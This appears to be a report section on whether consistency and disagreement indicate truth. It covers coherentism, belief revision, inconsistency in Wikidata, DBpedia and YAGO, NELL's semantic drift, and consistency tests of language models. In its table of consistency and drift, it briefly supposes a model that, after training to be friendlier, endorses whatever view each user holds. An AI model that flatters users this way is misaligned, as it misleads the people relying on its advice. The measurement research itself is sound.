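Disagreement sometimes tracks error even when the theory does not guarantee it. In Kirsch and Gal's experiment, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, although calibration could not explain why. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on unfamiliar picture styles. For networks pretrained on a large general collection, disagreement stayed close to error in most cases. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

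The theorem also covers a single model that samples its answers from its own probabilities. If a language model were calibrated in this sense, its rate of disagreement with itself on repeated questions would equal its error rate. But turning the randomness down to zero would remove the disagreement without correcting any errors, and fine-tuning that made the model more confident but no more accurate would have a similar effect. Agreement can also help estimate the accuracy of knowledge bases, as it did for NELL, a knowledge base that a program built by reading the web, but these estimates also depend on assumptions about how errors arise.

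### Questions without an answer key

The minimum error rate holds only if each question has one right answer. Many questions about values have no agreed answer, so a tester can't conclude that one of two conflicting recommendations is mistaken. If a model advises one user to report a colleague's small expense fraud and another in the same position to let it go, the contradiction shows only that the model has no settled recommendation.

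If a developer's rules permit only one answer to each test question, the disagreement rate sets a minimum on how often a model breaks them. When two answers to the same question differ, at least one breaks the rules, so the share of answers that break them is at least half the disagreement rate. The same minimum applies to any other set of rules that permits only one answer per question, including one that requires the opposite answers. Disagreement therefore shows that the model isn't fully following any such set of rules, but not which set it is closest to following.

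Probabilities are a partial exception. We can show without an answer key that inconsistent probabilities are costly, because they expose their holder to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

### Whether agreement indicates truth

Philosophers have long debated the reverse inference, from agreement to truth. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. In this debate "coherence" usually means mutual support, which is more than consistency. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" are consistent, but each makes the other less likely. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes all three fit together.

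Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, describes two traditional objections to coherentism. One is that beliefs can support each other perfectly without any connection to the outside world. The other is that every coherent system of beliefs could have an equally coherent rival that contradicts it. An update that replaced one such system with its rival would not change any measure of internal coherence.

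The main argument for coherentism uses the example of witnesses. In 1946 C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence, but so much agreement would be unlikely if the story were false.

Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each witness has a 30% chance of naming the culprit and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness names John, the probability that John did it rises from 10% to 30%. A second independent witness who names John raises it to 62%, and a third to 86%.

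The example assumes that the witnesses report independently and that each is more accurate than a random guess. If they copied their story from one another, the second and third reports would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 30%. If each named a suspect at random, it would stay at 10% however many agreed. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement could justify a belief even if the individual reports had no credibility. Michael Huemer and Olsson later proved that it could not under the standard definitions. If each report alone leaves the probability unchanged, and the reports are independent once the truth of the matter is fixed, two matching reports also leave it unchanged.

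Repeated answers from one language model do not meet the independence condition well. They come from the same weights and training data, so a mistake in that data can appear in every answer. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct than agreement among independent sources.

Greater mutual support among reports isn't a reliable sign that they are true, even when the reports are credible and independent. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) compares two sets of three reports. Before anyone reports, the chances that each set contains a given number of false claims are as follows.

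| False claims in the set | Set S | Set T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 10% | 70% |
| All three | 55% | 5% |

Let r stand for the reliability of the sources. At r = 0.9, a source is ten times as likely to make a claim that is true as one that is false, and at r = 0.5 it is twice as likely. If aᵢ is the prior chance that exactly i of the three claims are false, then after all three reports

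probability that every claim is true = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + a₃(1 − r)³)

At r = 0.9 this gives 61% for S and 65% for T, and at r = 0.5 it gives 17% and 15%. So a measure that ranks S as more coherent favors the set with the lower percentage when the sources are very reliable, and one that ranks T higher does so when they are less reliable. This applies to every measure that depends only on the probabilities of the claims and can rank any two sets. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked, since sometimes neither may be more coherent than the other.

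*The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson, 2005) proves a similar result for the simplest case, in which two witnesses say exactly the same thing. Suppose each witness has a 20% chance of knowing who the culprit is and otherwise names a suspect at random. If both name John, the probability that he is guilty is 69% with two suspects, 58% with ten and 87% with a hundred. It is lowest with ten because John was a less likely culprit to begin with than he was with two suspects, and the witnesses are more likely to agree by luck than they are with a hundred.

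Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure scores these three cases 2, 10 and 100, because agreement on something less probable is more striking. Moving from two suspects to ten therefore raises the measured coherence but lowers the probability of truth. Another measure, based on how far the claims overlap, gives all three cases the same score. Olsson proved that every measure has one of these two faults, and concluded that trying to define coherence is futile.

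Critics dispute the assumptions and their significance. Huemer came to doubt that the standard definition of independence is right. Others want to hold more factors fixed when comparing two sets of reports, though Olsson warns that with enough factors fixed, coherence would indicate truth by definition. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the theorem about reports with no credibility but denies that it refutes coherentism. In Poston's view, people may give weight to individual reports only after they notice that the reports agree. For example, Poston once ignored a strange shadow in a toddler's bedroom, and then ignored the toddler saying something like "snake". Poston took the possibility seriously only when an older child also mentioned a snake, and a search turned up a real one.

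A warning sign only needs to be right often enough, so a weaker link between coherence and truth might be sufficient. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere give some support for such a link. For almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually went with a higher probability of truth, though to different degrees. Researchers are also still looking for a better measure, and Hartmann himself has since proposed one with Borut Trpin in *Why Coherence Matters* (2023).

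Contradictions are more informative than agreement here, as they are with the disagreement bound. Olsson accepts that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs.

### How a system can reverse itself without contradiction

In the AGM model of belief revision, a system could change completely while staying consistent. This follows from two postulates. Success says that a revision always accepts the new statement, and Consistency says that the result is consistent unless the new statement contradicts itself. Revision is also meant to give up as few old beliefs as possible and, when there is a choice, to give up the least entrenched ones, which are those that matter least for explaining other things.

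Take a knowledge base that guides a medical adviser and contains three independent rules:

- a: the adviser must tell patients about side effects
- b: the adviser must mention cheaper alternatives
- c: the adviser must refuse gifts from drug companies

The next three revisions add "not a", "not b" and "not c", in that order. Each removes only the rule that contradicts the new statement.

| Version | Contents | Inconsistency | Original rules reversed |
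|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a, b, c | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| After "not a" | not a, b, c | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| After "not b" | not a, not b, c | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| After "not c" | not a, not b, not c | 0 | 3 of 3 |

Every rule has been reversed, but each version is consistent, so the inconsistency score stays at zero. Comparing each version with the one before it reveals one contradiction at a time. Only comparing the last version with the original reveals all three at once.

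Whether this is drift depends on what the updates were for. A clinic could reverse all three rules deliberately. But if its staff meant only to copy in routine guidance and didn't notice that a drug company wrote it, the change in the adviser's values is drift, because they didn't intend it. The success postulate makes the base vulnerable to this, because a new statement always overrides older ones that conflict with it.

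Logicians have designed alternatives that can reject new statements. In screened revision, which David Makinson proposed in 1997, the system ignores any statement that conflicts with a set of core beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision also describes semi-revision, which accepts a conflicting statement only if it has more value as knowledge than the beliefs it would replace. If the three rules were core beliefs, screened revision would block every step of the reversal. But it would protect bad core beliefs just as firmly, so it helps only if the right rules are chosen as core beliefs.

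The AGM model describes an ideal reasoner, but training does not guarantee that a language model is consistent at each step. The example therefore proves that drift can occur without inconsistency, not that this is common.

### Four combinations of consistency and drift

Every combination of consistency and drift is possible, as these cases show.

| | No drift | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Editors add a new bridge to an atlas, and all the other entries stay the same and agree with one another | A drug company's guidance reverses the adviser's three rules without the staff intending it |
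| **Inconsistent** | Two networks from one training procedure, like those of Jiang and colleagues, disagree about 30% of pictures before anyone has updated them | After training meant only to make a model friendlier, it endorses whatever view each user holds, including opposite views |

An alarm triggered by a high level of inconsistency would catch the overly agreeable model but miss the medical adviser. It would also flag the two networks, although nothing about them had changed. An alarm triggered only by a rise in inconsistency would not flag the networks, but it would still miss the medical adviser, and it would give a false alarm when an update corrects mistakes in only some wordings.

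### Why tests before an update are not enough

Two systems can also agree on everything and still react differently to the same update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, while Bob's belief about Smith follows from his beliefs that the party will support the subsidy and that she will vote for it if and only if the party does.

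Abe and Bob give the same answers when asked about the party and about Smith. Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects the opposite. Both are consistent before and after the news, but only Bob's belief about Smith depends on his belief about the party.

In this small example, asking whether Smith's vote depends on the party's position could reveal the difference in advance. But Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of testing a language model's answers before an update can guarantee how it will behave afterwards.

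## Inconsistency found in large knowledge bases as they grow

Large knowledge bases are rarely consistent. Wikidata, the largest one that anyone can edit, held more than 113 million items in August 2024. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) reports about 10 million violations that summer of just one kind of rule, which states that two classes have no members in common. But such a count doesn't reliably show how many facts are false, because it also depends on which rules a knowledge base has and how its editors organize it.

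### Violations in Wikidata

A Wikidata statement links an item to a value through a property, as in "Marie Curie, occupation, physicist". Editors attach rules to properties, such as the rule that only people, fictional characters and a few other classes can have an occupation. But Wikidata accepts statements that break these rules, so violations remain until somebody fixes them.

*A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) checked five of Wikidata's about 30 kinds of rule at the start of 2021, when the knowledge base held more than 1.1 billion statements. Editors class each rule as mandatory, normal or suggested. The table gives the share of statements that broke four kinds of rule.

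| Rule | Mandatory | Normal | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only certain classes may have the property | 0.08% | 0.76% | 20.29% |
| An item with this property must also have another | 0.02% | 0.82% | 8.01% |
| A link needs a matching link back, as with parent and child | 1.99% | 2.79% | 4.55% |
| A link must hold in both directions, as with spouses | 0.56% | 1.25% | 6.55% |

The strictest rules have the fewest violations, perhaps because editors fix those violations first or make a rule mandatory only when the data already fits it. A few properties account for most violations.

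Shenoy and colleagues also compared 311 weekly copies of Wikidata, going back to October 2014, and found 76.5 million statements that editors had permanently deleted. Of the deleted statements that a mandatory class rule covered, 33% had broken it, compared with 0.08% of those still in Wikidata. This is some evidence that violations indicate bad statements, but it isn't independent evidence, since editors may use lists of violations to decide what to delete, and more than a quarter of the deletions involved merged duplicates. Where a suggested rule required a second property, the pattern reversed, and only 3% of the deleted statements had broken the rule, compared with 8% of those that remained.

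The comparison doesn't show whether Wikidata became more consistent overall, because Shenoy and colleagues did not count the violations that new statements created or resolved. Their figures also can't be compared with the 2024 count to find a trend, because Doğan and Patel-Schneider checked a different rule.

That rule concerns disjoint classes, such as phonograph records and compact discs, which cannot share members. Wikidata's editors had declared 7,027 pairs of classes disjoint. Only 51 of these pairs had at least one class that fell under both. Doğan and Patel-Schneider found 86,042 violations by classes and 9,951,333 by individual items, counting a class or item once for each pair it violated.

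Most of these violations are inherited. If a class wrongly falls under two disjoint classes, so does everything below it. Doğan and Patel-Schneider therefore searched for the highest class in each conflict, which they call the culprit, and found 14,480 culprits. More than 10,600 of them were kinds of gene. Editors had used a single item, "gene", for both the physical molecule and a sequence of bases, which is abstract information. Removing the links that place "gene" under "abstract entity" would fix all the gene culprits.

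One edit can therefore change the total substantially. Before their main count, Doğan and Patel-Schneider corrected a similar confusion about "biological sequence", which alone was causing about 50,000 violations by classes, more than half the number that remained in all of Wikidata afterwards.

### What a violation turns out to be

Some violations are mistakes in the data. Wikidata listed "linguistic rights activist" as a kind of social movement, although an activist is a person. In other cases the rule is wrong. One rule divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft with no overlap, but a seaplane is both a watercraft and an aircraft. Another rule allowed only transport stops to have the property "towards". All 64 uses broke the rule, and 28 of them were for veins, where editors had sensibly used "towards" to give the direction of blood flow.

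Real exceptions also cause violations. Wikidata classed lakes as natural objects, but some lakes are artificial. Other violations come from decisions about what an item should represent. "Food waste" can mean discarded food or the act of wasting it, and an item that covers both falls under two disjoint classes.

A violation can also mean that a statement is missing. If Wikidata lists Ana as Ben's spouse but not Ben as Ana's, either the second statement is missing or the first is false.

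Unlike Doğan and Patel-Schneider, Paulheim and Gangemi (2015), in *Serving DBpedia with DOLCE*, report how common each cause is, in their case for DBpedia. A program builds DBpedia from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles, using mappings that volunteers write. Paulheim and Gangemi checked DBpedia against a version of DOLCE, a set of very general classes and rules that separates physical objects, social objects, events and so on. One statement listed the Royal Society as an award that Tim Berners-Lee had received. The Royal Society is an organization, so the statement conflicts with the rule that only awards can be listed there.

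Paulheim and Gangemi used a reasoner, a program that works out what a set of statements and rules implies, to check about 15 million statements. Checking each one separately would have taken more than a year. But two statements with the same relation and the same classes on each side must give the same result, so the reasoner only had to check 34,554 combinations, which took 25 hours. It found 3.65 million statements in conflict. They then grouped conflicts with similar explanations and inspected the 40 largest groups, which contained about 96% of the conflicts.

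| Cause | Example | Share of conflicts in the 40 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping to DOLCE written for an older version of DBpedia | "Team" used to link a stage of a career to a team, but now links a person to a team | 42.2% |
| One term for two related things | "Species" covers both species and individual animals, such as famous racehorses | 36.5% |
| Rule narrower than actual use | "Team" was meant for people, but the data also links events to the teams that took part | 16.8% |
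| Term matched to the wrong DOLCE term | "Commander" was matched to a relation between two objects, but usually links an event to a person | 3.8% |
| Thing in the wrong class | Madrid appears as an agent, a class for people and organizations | 0.3% |
| Error in how terms relate | "Team" counts as equivalent to "club", which only athletes may have | 0.3% |

Only the misclassifications, at 0.3%, are straightforwardly false facts. The largest cause was that DBpedia's makers changed its terms without updating the mapping to DOLCE, which produced almost 1.5 million conflicts without making any fact false. An alarm that compared versions by their number of conflicts would have flagged this maintenance problem as a change in the facts in the knowledge base.

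Another 13,537 conflicts resembled too few others to form a group. Paulheim and Gangemi checked a random 100 of these by hand and judged 64 of the statements false, 30 correct and 6 unclear. The most common error came from links inside longer phrases. For example, DBpedia gave "bagel" as the occupation of a television character who worked in a bagel shop. These 13,537 conflicts make up only 0.4% of the total, so a rise in false facts of this kind would barely change the overall count.

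### Why few rules mean few violations

DBpedia's own rules flagged 97,749 statements, or 0.65%, as inconsistent. Adding the DOLCE ontology raised the share to 24.36%, although the statements themselves did not change. Paulheim and Gangemi cite an estimate that 2.8% of the relations expressed by Wikipedia links are wrong, which they take as a rough guide to DBpedia's error rate. If that is about right, DBpedia's own rules flagged less than a quarter as many statements as were wrong, and adding DOLCE raised that to almost nine times as many.

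A knowledge base can be inconsistent only if it contains statements that rule something out. "Rome is a city" and "Rome is an animal" don't contradict each other unless the base also states that no city is an animal. Most knowledge bases contain few such statements. Wikidata has millions of classes but only 7,027 pairs declared disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. A general rule can still cover many classes, as does the one separating abstract entities from concrete objects, which applies to 1.3 million classes on one side and 2.8 million on the other. But most of the disjointness statements concern very narrow classes, such as "first Monday of the month".

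Differences in rules also make it hard to compare bases. In *Analysing Large Inconsistent Knowledge Graphs*, De Groot, Raad and Schlobach searched three large collections for contradictions, including LOD-a-lot, which combines data from thousands of web sources. For each contradiction, they found a minimal inconsistent subset and replaced the names in it with variables. For example, if a pizza topping belongs to both "cheese topping" and "vegetable topping", which are disjoint, the pattern is "X belongs to Y and Z, which are disjoint". Other contradictions of the same form count under the same pattern.

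| Collection | Statements | Contradictions | Contradictions per million statements | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOD-a-lot | 28.4 billion | 1.1 billion | 39,000 | 222 |
| DBpedia | 1.04 billion | 101,349 | 97 | 13 |
| YAGO | 159 million | 18.1 million | 114,000 | 135 |

By this count, YAGO, which draws on Wikipedia and two other sources, is more than 1,000 times as inconsistent as DBpedia. But the experiment with DOLCE suggests that DBpedia scores well partly because it has few rules for its data to break.

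The number of contradictions found also depends on how thoroughly a program searches. The collections were too large to check whole, so de Groot and colleagues divided them into overlapping pieces of at most 5,000 statements. They chose this limit after testing a smaller collection of 888,017 statements, where pieces of up to 500 statements revealed no patterns of contradiction, and pieces of up to 5,000 and up to 100,000 both revealed 39. In the larger collections, the method may miss contradictions that span more than 5,000 statements.

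As in Wikidata, a few sources produce most of the contradictions in LOD-a-lot. One pattern covers almost 46 million of them, while half of the patterns cover about 23,000 or fewer each.

### NELL and semantic drift

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, is one of the few knowledge bases whose accuracy researchers measured repeatedly as it grew. It began extracting facts from the web in January 2010 and continued for years, training on the facts it had already accepted. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days.

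NELL started with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays which sport, each with 10 to 15 examples. Four components then looked for more facts. The first learned phrases that surround known examples, such as "mayor of X" for cities. The second searched lists and tables on web pages, the third used the spelling and form of names, and the fourth inferred new relations from accepted ones. NELL accepted a proposed fact if one component assigned it more than 90% confidence or if several components proposed it. The components then retrained on the enlarged base and repeated the process.

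This process risks semantic drift, in which early mistakes lead to more mistakes until a category's meaning changes. Suppose a program starts with chickens, ducks and turkeys as examples of animals. All three often follow "roast" in text, so the program treats "roast X" as a sign of an animal and adds potatoes. Potatoes often follow "mashed", so it starts using that pattern too and adds turnips. After enough rounds, the "animal" category has become a category of food.

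NELL used consistency rules to limit drift. Its designers specified which categories were mutually exclusive, and NELL rejected a new member of one category if it already belonged to an excluded one. For example, it would not classify potatoes as animals if it had already classified them as vegetables. Its components also used members of one category as negative examples for the categories it excluded. For relations, NELL checked types, so it could accept that X plays for Y only if X was at least a candidate athlete and Y at least a candidate team.

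These checks depend on the order in which facts arrive. NELL never withdrew a belief in this period, so if potatoes had first been added as animals, the rule would have blocked adding them as vegetables, and the base would have been consistent but wrong. The checks also missed mistakes that did not conflict with anything in the base. For example, NELL accepted that Dublin Airport was a city in Ireland.

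To estimate precision, the share of accepted beliefs that are correct, human judges checked 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each third of the run.

| Rounds of learning | Beliefs added | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

With samples of this size, each estimate could easily be off by several percentage points, but that is too little to explain the fall. By these estimates, about 64,000 of the 242,453 beliefs were wrong, and half of those came from the last third of the run. Drift may not be the only reason, because NELL probably found the easiest facts first and left harder ones for later.

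People corrected very little. The designers planned for someone to spend 10 to 15 minutes a day keeping NELL on track, but in this run a person only spent a few minutes after every tenth round screening the general inference rules that NELL proposed. These rules could produce only relations, which made up 5% of the beliefs, so nobody directly corrected the other 95%.

An inconsistency score for NELL's accepted beliefs would have been a poor warning of drift. NELL rejected candidates that conflicted with its existing beliefs, so the score would probably have stayed low while the error rate among new beliefs rose from 10% to 43%. The number of rejected candidates might have been a better warning, since a drifting category should produce more candidates that conflict with other categories. Carlson and colleagues don't report that number. They also didn't run NELL without the rules for rejecting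 candidates, so their experiment doesn't show how much those rules limited the drift.

NELL has only limited bearing on neural language models. Both kinds of system can train on their own output, and errors could accumulate in either. But NELL stored each belief separately and could test it against the others before accepting it, a test that neural network training doesn't include. We therefore can't infer from NELL's record how soon contradictions would appear in a drifting language model, or whether they would appear before other signs of harm.

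### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Carlson and colleagues needed human judges to detect NELL's decline. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tried to estimate the accuracy of NELL's components without labels, using how often the components agreed. Disagreement alone gives only a minimum error, but researchers can estimate the error itself if they have at least three classifiers and make some assumptions about their mistakes.

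Consider classifiers that answer yes or no, for example to whether a name refers to a city. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is how often both are wrong at once, their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

If they make mistakes independently, then e₁₂ = e₁e₂. With three classifiers, this gives three equations and three unknown error rates, so the equations can be solved:

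(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of names, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first classifier's error rate is either 10% or 90%. Both fit the agreement rates, because reversing every answer from all three classifiers would leave those rates unchanged. Platanios and colleagues assume that each classifier is better than chance, which gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% for classifiers 1, 2 and 3.

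The method was tested on 15 NELL categories with about 20,000 labeled names in each, and the labels were used only to check the results. With three classifiers and independence assumed, the estimated error rates differed from the true rates by about 2.8 percentage points, and some estimates were impossible values.

It was wrong to assume that NELL's components made independent mistakes, although its designers had tried to make them err in different ways. Platanios and colleagues compared how often pairs of classifiers were wrong together with how often they would have been if their mistakes were independent. On average, the actual rate differed from the expected rate by about eight times the expected rate. For example, two independent classifiers that are each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong on 0.25% of names. If the actual rate exceeded that by eight times as much, they would both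 be wrong on about 2.3%.

Their better method drops the assumption that classifiers make mistakes independently. Four classifiers then give 11 equations but 15 unknowns, because every combination of classifiers has its own rate of shared mistakes. Of the many solutions that fit, the method picks the one in which mistakes are as close to independent as the observed agreement allows. This reduced the estimation error to about half a percentage point and ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. The method did less well on a second task, in which classifiers used brain scans to tell which of two story passages a person had been reading. Its estimates were off by about 4 percentage points with eight classifiers and 11 with four.

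*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical rules that connect classifiers answering different questions. If one classifier labels a name a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong. Another rule is that every cat is an animal. The method estimates the error rates and true labels that best fit both the classifiers' answers and these rules.

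The new method was tested on 553,940 names and six of NELL's classifiers. Its estimates of each classifier's error rate were off by an average of about 2.5 percentage points with seven categories and 3 points with eleven. The best earlier methods were off by 3.8 and 4.9 points on the same data. The rules probably account for part of the improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how much, because the new method also estimated error rates better on data without any rules.

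A mistake that all the classifiers shared would still go unnoticed unless it broke one of the rules.

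## Tests of factual and logical consistency in language models

A language model has no list of stored statements to search for contradictions, so testers have to ask it questions and compare the answers. The resulting score depends on the questions, the model's settings and the rule for deciding whether two answers match. These tests are good at finding unstable answers, but they miss errors that a model repeats every time.

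### How to build a test

1. Choose facts with short answers, such as a name, a date or a yes or no.
2. Write several wordings of each question for a paraphrase test, or logically linked questions for a logical test.
3. Collect the answers, either one for each wording or many for the same wording.
4. Decide which answers match. "The US" and "America" are different words but the same answer.
5. Turn the matches into a score.

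Suppose ten wordings of a question produce seven answers A and three answers B. The simplest score is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of answers that match. Ten answers form 45 pairs. The seven As form 21 matching pairs and the three Bs form 3, so

pairwise agreement = (21 + 3) / 45 ≈ 53%

Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. It is zero when they all match and grows as they divide more evenly among more alternatives. If pᵢ is the share of answers of type i, then

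entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. An even split between two answers gives 0.69 nats, and ten different answers give 2.30.

Logical tests use a constraint-violation rate:

violation rate = violated rules / rules whose condition the model accepts

Suppose a consistency test has 20 rules such as "if a kiwi is a bird, it has lungs." The model accepts the condition of 12 rules but rejects the conclusion of 3 of those 12, so its violation rate is 25%. The other eight rules don't count because a model can't break a rule whose condition it rejects. A model could therefore get a low rate by rejecting most conditions, so testers should also report how many it accepted.

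ParaRel (2021) tested whether earlier language models gave the same answer when a fill-in-the-blank statement was reworded. BeliefBank (2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers and used a logic solver to change some of those that contradicted each other. ConCoRD (2022) used a second model to find contradictions among possible answers and chose the most consistent set. Semantic entropy (2023) groups answers by meaning before calculating entropy, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

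Another method from this period is to ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by about 17.9%. Agreement among the answers is therefore often a useful sign that an answer is correct.

### Results from recent models

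*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests logical consistency by asking 12 models to compare every pair of items in a set, for example by which came first. Each answer becomes an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. A program can line the items up so that every arrow points forward, unless some arrows form a loop, which means the answers contradict each other.

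Suppose a model compares events A, B, C and D in pairs and orders every pair correctly, except that it puts D before A. One of its six judgments then conflicts with the order A, B, C, D, so its inconsistency score is 1/6, or 17%. Finding the order that conflicts with the fewest judgments is too slow for large sets of events, so Lin and colleagues used an approximate method, which can make the score too high.

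The table shows some of their results for three sets of 20 dated items and for the east–west positions of US states.

| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent | US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 79.5% |

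None of the 12 models was fully consistent. Lin and colleagues attribute many of the east–west mistakes to negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. A model that put every item in reverse order would also score zero.

In a separate test, the models had to work out the relationships among 11 family members from ten given relationships. The correct answers are known, so the score is an ordinary error rate, which was 2% for o4-mini and 10% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 once described the same person as both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

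Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 older open models on multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options or varying the prompt in other ways. On a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, and their accuracy barely varied with the order of the options. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions, and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 31%. Accuracy held steady because each model gained about as many correct answers as it lost from one shuffle to the next.

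More recent models do much better on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The tasks include counting mugs in a picture and putting words in order. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had previously gotten wrong, so the scores understate how reliable models are on everyday questions. They also required that at least three of four people could solve the original question in each group.

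The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on four tries at each of the four variants, or 16 times in all. A model that was right 97% of the time with independent errors would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its tries.

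| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the first three figures are almost the same, so it gets most questions either right every time or wrong every time. Asking it the same question again would reveal few of its remaining errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's answers are much less stable, so asking again would reveal many more of its errors.

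The exam compares answers with an answer key, so it measures reliable correctness, not internal consistency.

### When replies agree but a hidden choice changes

A model's replies can be consistent even if something they supposedly depend on keeps changing. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a version of twenty questions. One model secretly picked one of ten numbers, or one of ten things, and another asked yes-or-no questions to identify it. After each reply, the researchers asked the first model what it had picked, but they did this in a copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect later replies.

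Another model checked GPT-4o's replies and found no contradictions. But in every game, GPT-4o's answer about what it had picked changed at least once. The researchers had set its randomness to zero, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the changes. The table shows results from the number game.

| Model | Turns on which the hidden choice changed | Games with contradictory replies |
|---|---|---|
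| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |

The two models with no contradictory replies changed their hidden choice most often. After one kind of fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-14B changed its hidden choice on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but its replies still contained contradictions in every game. After another kind, 14% of games contained contradictions, down from 100%, but the hidden choice still changed on 32% of turns.

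Because the choice never appeared in the conversation, the models may have produced a new one each time someone asked, rather than changing one they had already made. When Luo and colleagues stated the choice in the conversation, it stayed stable. A test that checks only for contradictory replies would miss the instability under either explanation.

### How reliable the scores are

A model's temperature is the setting that controls how random its answers are. At temperature T, the model raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a question with a single word, choosing A with probability 70% and B with probability 30% at temperature 1. Two separately sampled answers then match 58% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 84% and 16%, and two answers match 74% of the time. Near zero,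 the model almost always answers A. Because temperature changes how often answers match even when the model's weights stay the same, comparisons between versions have to use the same temperature.

The amount of reasoning matters too. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right for 63% of the groups when it used little reasoning and for 80% when it used more.

Ganesh and colleagues count a question as unstable if any two versions of the prompt produce different answers, so adding versions can raise the count but never lower it. If each version had an independent 5% chance of producing an unusual answer, ten versions would produce at least one for about 40% of questions. A program generated some of the rewordings, and they didn't check that each one kept the original meaning. If a rewording changed the meaning, a different answer might have been correct.

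Novikova and colleagues cite research in which models gave different factual answers, including different medical advice, when asked the same question in different languages.

Consistency tests can misjudge whether two answers match. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) counts two answers as matching if they share at least half of the distinct words they contain between them. This rule wrongly matches "John Adams" with "John Quincy Adams", a different president, and misses the match between "USA" and "United States".

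Language models can judge meaning better, but even rare mistakes matter when a test requires every answer to match. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. If all the answers meant the same thing and a judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly marking each pair as different, it would accept all 120 pairs only about 30% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster on a few unusual wordings, so a judge should usually accept all the pairs more often than this.

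Judges also have to decide whether answers are correct. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers their judge had marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% as possibly correct or defensible. Multiple-choice questions avoid most matching problems, but they don't reflect how people usually talk to a model.

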